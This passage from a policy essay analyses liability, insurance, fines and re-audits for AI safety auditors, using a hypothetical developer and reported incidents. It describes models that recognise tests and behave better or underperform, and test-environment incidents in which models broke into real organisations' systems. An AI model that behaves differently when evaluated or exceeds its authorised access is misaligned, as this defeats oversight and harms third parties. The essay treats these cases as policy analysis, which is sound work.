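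Low demand was probably a problem too. Companies already had to pay for an ordinary audit, and managers with something to hide would not have volunteered to have their premium published. A law requiring AI developers to buy the insurance could create demand, but insurers would still have to be willing to sell it.

### What AI insurers cover

Insurers sell some AI cover. Weil reports that Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, that underwriters at Lloyd's back policies for losses from chatbot errors, and that some cyber policies now cover fraud that uses deepfakes (faked recordings or images of real people). These policies mostly protect businesses that use or sell AI products against fairly ordinary losses. Tomei and colleagues point out that even these losses can be difficult to insure, because many products rely on the same few underlying models and one fault could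 produce claims across several industries at once.

Other insurers have been trying to avoid AI losses. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for any actual or alleged use of AI. If the model injured a patient, a hospital could therefore find that neither its own policy nor Tarn's covered the injury.

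The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance with audits. Its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, covers areas including security, safety and reliability, and the company says that certification involves an independent audit and repeated technical tests. An insurer that pays insurance claims on the agents it certifies has a reason to test them well. But the company also earns money when more businesses adopt its standard, so its assertion that certified agents are safer needs independent evidence. The certificate also covers only a particular business's agents, so it would not show whether Tarn had reported its biological test scores correctly.

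Trout, who works for that company but did this research with outside funding, does not expect the market to cover AI catastrophes by itself. He wants a law that requires the few largest developers to insure against catastrophes only. It would forbid them to use a *captive*, an insurer that the developer owns, because the developer would then still bear the risk. Weil relies on competition between insurers, but Trout would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally a *mutual*, which its policyholders own.

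A single insurer would not have to lower its prices or weaken its checks to win clients from a rival. If the developers jointly owned that insurer, as a mutual, OpenAI would help pay for Anthropic's accidents, so it would want Anthropic's inspections to be thorough. But because the developers would own their inspector, they might agree to inspect one another leniently, particularly for dangers so large that the mutual could never pay for the damage.

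## What would a liability rule for AI safety auditors have to solve?

Insurance could compensate the victims of a false disclosure, but insurers would have little reason to investigate dangers too large for them to cover. A legislature might therefore want auditors to pay for their mistakes. Its rule would have to deal with losses larger than any auditor's assets, auditors who refuse the work, and safety claims that nobody can prove false. Harm may also come late or never, developers may deceive their auditors, and auditors may write vaguely to protect themselves. Lawyers and regulators have a remedy for each problem, but several remedies give auditors less reason to check. With the numbers in the Tarn example, only one of four rules makes a small auditor look for faults. That rule combines fines for false factual statements with random re-audits, but it does not address judgments of risk.

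### Losses larger than the auditor's assets

Even a well-funded AI evaluator would probably have too little money to compensate the victims of a catastrophe. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* reports that Irregular, which runs security tests on AI models, raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million. If a $1 billion judgment bankrupted such a company, its owners would lose the whole business, which gives them some reason to be careful, but the victims could collect only whatever cash it had left.

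Compulsory insurance would give victims more to collect. Suppose the law made Tarn's $50 million auditor buy $450 million of cover on top of its own assets. The insurer would expect to pay about $0.9 million per audit if the auditor checked nothing, and $0.24 million if it found 73 per cent of faults. If the insurer could tell how carefully the auditor checked and set the premium accordingly, the small auditor would work as carefully as the $500 million one, but if it charged every auditor the same, the small auditor would still check nothing.

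Insurers have no record of claims against AI auditors on which to base those prices. In Germany, where auditors of company accounts must carry liability insurance, the insurers' association GDV, whose industry sells that insurance, welcomed new rules on the minimum cover without reservation.

Securities scholar John Coffee would make auditors strictly liable but limit what they pay to a multiple of their revenue from the client, perhaps ten times the highest annual figure in recent years. Partnoy (2004), in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, replied that an auditor would face the same maximum penalty whether a fraud cost investors $100 or $100 million, and so would be too careful about small frauds and not careful enough about large ones.

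A liability limit of ten times the audit fee may work tolerably well for ordinary accounting fraud. Partnoy cites an average American audit fee of $1.3 million, which would make the limit $13 million, not far below the average settlement of $15 to $25 million in investors' class actions at the time. But AI audits could combine a small fee with an enormous loss. In the Tarn example, the $500 million auditor breaks even at a fee of about $0.71 million. With a limit of ten times that fee, it would expect to pay about $140,000 for hiding a fault and to lose $2.5 million by reporting one. The limit would have to be about 175 times the fee before the auditor reported a fault it knew about, and about 320 times before it looked for one.

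Partnoy also asks what would count as revenue. Tarn could pay its auditor very little for the audit and a great deal for consulting, so a rule that counted only audit fees would be easy to avoid. Another of his objections is that an auditor could not easily charge risky clients more, because a higher fee would increase its liability. This objection seems weaker here, because Tarn's auditor would have to pay damages after only one audit in 500, even if it checked nothing. An extra dollar on the fee would add ten dollars to the limit and about two cents to the expected damages.

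Coffee objects to Partnoy's own scheme, in which auditors compete over the percentage of the client's damages they will pay, because he expects the few large firms to offer no more than the legal minimum. Partnoy answers that publishing the percentages would give smaller firms a new way to compete. A small AI auditor could promise to pay 30 per cent of Tarn's damages, but if it had only $50 million, it could pay no more than 5 per cent of $1 billion in damages.

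### Auditors who turn the work down

Rating agencies escaped a harsher American rule by refusing to let borrowers quote their ratings, and AI auditors could respond to a harsh rule in much the same way, by refusing work. Auditors who did so would be hard to replace. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues listed the need to increase the number of AI auditors quickly without lowering quality among the field's most urgent challenges.

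European officials had a similar worry about accountants in 2008. Charlie McCreevy, the commissioner responsible for the EU's internal market, said that "unlimited liability combined with insufficient insurance cover is no longer tenable", according to Insurance Journal's *EU Seeks to Limit Auditor Liability to Boost Sector, Attract Insurance* (2008). The European Commission's recommendation on *the limitation of the civil liability of statutory auditors and audit firms* (2008) asked member states to limit what auditors of listed companies could owe, except for intentional breaches of duty. It suggested three methods:

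- a maximum sum, or a formula for calculating one;
- proportionate liability, under which an auditor pays only for its own contribution to the loss;
- a limit that the company and its auditor agree between themselves.

Shareholders had to approve an agreed limit, the company had to disclose it in the notes to its accounts, and a court could review it. These safeguards would help less with an AI audit, because Tarn's shareholders are not the people most likely to fall ill. The Commission also wanted injured parties to receive fair compensation under any of the methods, but it did not explain how a low cap could provide that after a large loss.

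Germany used to cap auditors' liability at €1 million per audit, or €4 million if the client was a listed company, even when several people had taken part in the audit, according to a paper for the Bundestag, the German parliament. Baker McKenzie's *The Impact of the FISG for Auditors in Germany* (2021) says the cap protected even auditors who had been grossly negligent. Then Wirecard, a payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had approved those accounts for years.

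Since 1 July 2021, a German reform has exposed grossly negligent auditors of listed German companies to unlimited liability. It raised the liability cap for ordinary negligence in those audits to €16 million. Bloomberg Tax's *How the Wirecard Case Has Impacted the German Audit Market* reports that the reform also stopped auditors from giving tax advice to listed clients and from extending an engagement beyond ten years.

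The German auditors' chamber, WPK (2020), predicted that insurance would become more expensive or unavailable and that many medium-sized firms would stop auditing. The auditors' institute, IDW, called unlimited liability for gross negligence uninsurable, and GDV also expected many auditors to leave. All three were commenting on drafts of the law, and the two auditors' bodies represented people who might have to pay under it. Their forecasts don't show that firms left, but they are a reason to track how many remain.

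A cap on damages that is low enough to reassure auditors may be too low to make them check. Suppose that courts again required $0.45 million of checking on Tarn's disclosure but capped damages at $20 million. The $500 million auditor would expect to pay only $0.4 million for hiding or missing a fault, so it would do no checking. It would find meeting the standard worthwhile only if the cap were above about $430 million.

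Germany's distinction between ordinary and gross negligence is probably more useful than its cap. An auditor that overlooked one platform out of thirty could predict its maximum loss, while one that signed without opening any filter logs would lose the cap's protection. But gross negligence could be hard to prove, and Baker McKenzie noted that the draft law put that burden on the injured party. The claim also belongs mainly to the audited company, so a similar rule for AI would do little for the hospital or the stranger.

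### Claims that nobody can prove false

In 2025 developers and outside evaluators reported that several leading models could often tell a test from ordinary use. Some mentioned this in their written reasoning. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would for a customer, or perform below its ability. Tarn's model could therefore be dangerous even if it scored below the alarm threshold on all four biological tests and the auditor reported the scores correctly.

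A court could not easily blame the auditor for that. Testing methods are immature, and Brundage and colleagues complain that public information rarely shows whether an evaluation's conclusions hold outside the test. The two sides' experts might disagree about what the scores meant, with no accepted way to settle it.

One remedy is to hold auditors liable only for stated facts and procedures. Tarn's auditor would vouch that the released version scored 14 per cent on a named test, that the filters ran on every listed platform on the release date, and that its staff had searched the transcripts for signs that the model recognised the test. Someone could later check each statement against the model, the logs or the auditor's own files. If the auditor added that it thought the remaining risk was low, that would be an opinion, and readers could not claim damages over it.

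But the hospital might infer from a report of correct test scores that the model was safe. An auditor would also have reason to spend its time on the statements it could be held liable for. With a week left, it would rather check a twentieth log than consider whether the tests measured the right thing.

Requiring auditors to state what they did about the tests' weaknesses would help a little. Their duty could also cover the factual claims behind a judgment, as when the Australian court examined the figures S&P had fed into its model. But an auditor can check every input and still be wrong about the risk, and no liability rule can do much about that until the tests improve.

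### Harm that comes late or never

For about eleven months, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not cover its contractors' traffic. If nobody used that gap to hurt anyone, an auditor who missed it would not be liable under a rule that requires an injury.

Lawsuits are slow even when the loss is large and obvious. *Why Do Auditors Fail?* (Coffee, 2019) describes how the accounting firm PwC missed a $2.3 billion fraud at Colonial Bank, an Alabama bank that failed after the 2008 financial crisis. A court awarded the government's deposit insurer $625.3 million in 2018, and the two sides later settled for $335 million. An AI auditor might close, merge or change its whole staff over a similar period.

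Good records make it possible to find old errors. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 past test runs and disclosed that its models had entered real organisations' systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). If it had deleted the transcripts, the errors might never have been found. Illinois, unlike California, will not require AI auditors to keep their supporting documents.

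Anyone who suspects an error also needs to see the records. On 11 December 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that an auditor must tell the audited company what the auditor's working files contain and let the company inspect them, according to the law firm SZA. Wirecard's insolvency administrator had asked EY for the files. Tarn's managers would have little reason to use such a right while they were happy with a favourable report, but it would be valuable to an administrator who took over after Tarn failed. The hospital would need its own right to inspect the files, or a regulator who could inspect them on its behalf.

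A legislature could also penalise a false statement as soon as someone discovers it, even if no one has been injured. The penalty would have to require a material falsehood, not just a defect in the audit work. Coffee cites a 2017 report by an international group of audit regulators, whose members found deficiencies in 40 per cent of the audits they inspected. If AI auditors did no better, a fine for every deficiency would punish almost all of them, including many whose conclusions were right.

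Fines and compulsory records might also discourage auditors from writing down their doubts. A court could respond by treating a missing record as evidence against the auditor, which would at least make keeping no record riskier for the auditor than keeping an imperfect one.

### Developers who mislead their auditors

An auditor depends on the developer for most of its evidence. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI supplied most of the transcripts only after the researchers pointed out what was missing. This shows how a developer could steer an auditor towards the wrong conclusion by leaving out evidence, even if OpenAI did not intend to deceive anyone.

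The obvious remedy is a legal right of access. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors interview staff and examine model internals, training processes, and records of how the company allocates computing power and makes decisions, with more access for audits that give more assurance. A developer that withheld or forged evidence should face a separate penalty. But wider access also increases the auditor's exposure, because a court can later say that the auditor should have noticed a warning in the files. French courts reasoned this way about TÜV and the purchasing records of the breast implant maker PIP.

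Proportionate liability seems fair to an auditor that Tarn deceived, but it can discourage checking. Suppose a jury would give the $500 million auditor 10 per cent of the blame for missing a fault and 50 per cent for hiding one. The auditor would then expect to lose $2 million by missing the fault, $2.5 million by reporting it and $10 million by hiding it. It would report any fault it found, but it would lose less by missing the fault, so it would not look. It would spend nothing on checks unless its share of the blame for a missed fault exceeded 22.5 per cent.

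A good-faith defence would excuse an auditor that worked honestly and followed recognised procedures. NTIA reported in 2024 that several organisations wanted legal protection for researchers, and perhaps some auditors, who make genuine efforts to evaluate AI systems. It suggested first consulting both the people such a defence would protect and the people affected by AI. The Future Society also warned NTIA about "liability-washing", in which a company commissions an outside audit to escape its own liability. If the auditor has a good-faith defence and Tarn can cite the audit as evidence of care, the stranger who fell ill might recover nothing from either.

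The defence should therefore fail if the auditor's own files contained a warning that it did not follow up. An auditor deceived by expertly forged logs would still be protected, although it might have to spend a lot on lawyers to prove its defence. After a court dismissed claims against PwC by investors in the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, PwC still paid $50 million towards a settlement with them. Coffee describes the payment as the price of avoiding an appeal.

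### When the test itself does the damage

Most arguments about auditors' liability concern an auditor that fails to notice a danger. In 2026 an evaluator's own tests may have created one.

Irregular sets AI models realistic hacking exercises, with targets and tools. ComplexDiscovery reports that it operated the test environments in incidents disclosed by Anthropic and Meta, and in another that OpenAI reported on 4 August. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the environment connected to the internet. Its models gained unauthorised access to three organisations, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*. Meta blamed a configuration error by the same firm. (eSecurity Planet also appears to count the Hugging Face attack among the firm's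 incidents, but ComplexDiscovery describes the OpenAI case as a separate one.)

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular emphasised that the problem was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", and that it had no open issues. In other words, the environment had not been properly sealed, so the models did not have to break out of it. This is a good defence of the technology, but it reflects badly on whoever was responsible for the configuration.

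The companies whose systems the models entered could argue that somebody had carelessly given a hacking agent access to the internet, and they would not have to show that they had relied on a report. They might sue the developer, Irregular or both, and each defendant could blame the other. A court would also have to decide whether the cost of cleaning up a computer system is property damage or a purely financial loss, which is usually harder to recover.

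It makes sense for a good-faith defence to protect AI auditors who make an honest error in a difficult judgment, but it should not cover a failure to keep a dangerous test away from outsiders, which is closer to a lapse in ordinary workplace safety. The contract could require both sides to confirm before each test that the environment is offline.

Liability for careless tests could affect accuracy. An evaluator afraid of being sued might remove so many tools and connections that the test no longer resembles a real attack, making the model look less capable than it is. But a badly isolated test can also be inaccurate, since a model with an unexpected internet connection may solve a problem it would otherwise fail.

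### Auditors who write less

Tuch points out that gatekeepers may care more about escaping liability than about preventing wrongdoing. The easiest way for Tarn's auditor to escape liability is to use vaguer wording. It could replace "the filters were running on every platform" with "the safeguards appeared broadly consistent with the company's description", which would be very hard to prove false.

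Careful reviewers already write conclusions that would help a court little in judging their work. METR described a sabotage risk as "very low but not negligible". That was an honest summary of uncertain evidence, and METR explained its reasons, but an auditor that had done no work could have written the same phrase.

A law could instead list the factual claims that every audit must cover and require the auditor to mark each one as true, false or undetermined, with whatever explanation it wanted to add. Brundage and colleagues want reports to have a standard structure that gives the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations.

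Auditors worried about damages would probably mark too many claims as undetermined. Regulators could publish how often each auditor did this, and refuse to accept a report as clean if an important claim remained undetermined. Coffee has proposed something similar for accountants. Their regulator would publicly grade them on a curve, so that some had to get low grades, and holders of perhaps 10 per cent of a company's shares could propose a new auditor. A public count of undetermined claims would still help the hospital, although a curve would mean little with only three AI auditors and Tarn's shareholders might prefer a lenient auditor.

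Rewards could motivate auditors to find faults where the threat of liability only makes them cautious. Cunningham's *Beyond Liability* argues that the emphasis on liability discourages gatekeepers from taking on tasks such as looking for fraud, and recommends rewarding those who do them well. Suppose nobody could sue Tarn's auditor, but a public fund paid it $5 million for each material fault that a second team confirmed. If Tarn could not drop the auditor, the auditor would find 60 per cent of faults, at a cost to the fund of about $0.3 million per audit. The auditor's wealth would not matter. But somebody would have to define "material fault" narrowly enough that auditors were not paid for finding trivial ones.

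### Four rules compared

The table uses numbers from the earlier model, in which an unchecked disclosure leads to $5 million of harm on average. An auditor that reports a fault expects to lose $2.5 million in future fees, unless Tarn cannot drop the auditor.

The comparison needs some further assumptions:

- Under negligence, courts require the same $0.45 million of checking as before. An auditor that hides a fault always counts as negligent.
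- Under the system of fines, a second team repeats one audit in five and detects 80 per cent of the false factual statements that the auditor missed or hid.
- The fine is $40 million, however careful the auditor was. The auditor faces no damages as well, and the re-audit comes too late to prevent any harm.
- Every fault is in a statement of fact, as in Tarn's two sentences.

| Rule | Faults found by the $50m auditor | Faults found by the $500m auditor | Expected harm that remains ($50m / $500m auditor) |
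|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | None | None | $5m / $5m |
| Negligence, capped at $20m | None | None | $5m / $5m |
| Negligence, capped at $450m | None | 89% | $5m / $0.5m |
| Uncapped strict liability | None | 73% | $5m / $1.3m |
| Fines and re-audits, Tarn can drop its auditor | 49% | 49% | $2.6m / $2.6m |
| Fines and re-audits, Tarn cannot drop its auditor | 69% | 69% | $1.6m / $1.6m |

For a rich auditor, negligence liability with a very high cap works best if courts know what careful work looks like, which is a lot to assume in such a young field. Strict liability does not require a standard of care, but it still has no effect on a small auditor.

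Fines and re-audits work equally well for both auditors because both can afford the fine, and an auditor that hides or misses a fault pays it 16 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for damages. Preventing Tarn from dropping its auditor also helps under strict liability, but less. The $500 million auditor would find 80 per cent of faults instead of 73 per cent, and the $50 million auditor would still find none.

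The fine is very large for an audit that might cost $0.6 million. A court might find it disproportionate, or small auditors might refuse to risk most of their assets on one report. If the fine were $10 million, an auditor that Tarn could not drop would report the faults it came across but would not look for more. Regulators could keep the auditor's incentive the same as in the table by repeating half of the audits and setting the fine at $16 million.

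The assumption that most favours the fines is that every fault is factual. If half of the faults were in judgments about risk that nobody could prove wrong, an auditor that Tarn could not drop would find only 38 per cent of the factual faults, because each check would be less likely to find a punishable fault. The expected harm would rise from $1.6 million to about $4.1 million. If Tarn could drop its auditor, the auditor would stop checking. Uncapped strict liability would have the same problem. The $500 million auditor would find 47 per cent of the factual faults, and about $3.8 million of expected harm would remain.

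The table also leaves out false alarms, which fines could handle better than damages. If a second team finds that filters the auditor reported as off were in fact running, the regulator can fine the auditor for that error too. If the remedy were a lawsuit, Tarn would have to sue its own auditor over an unfavourable report, and the customers who went without a sound model would probably never know about the error.
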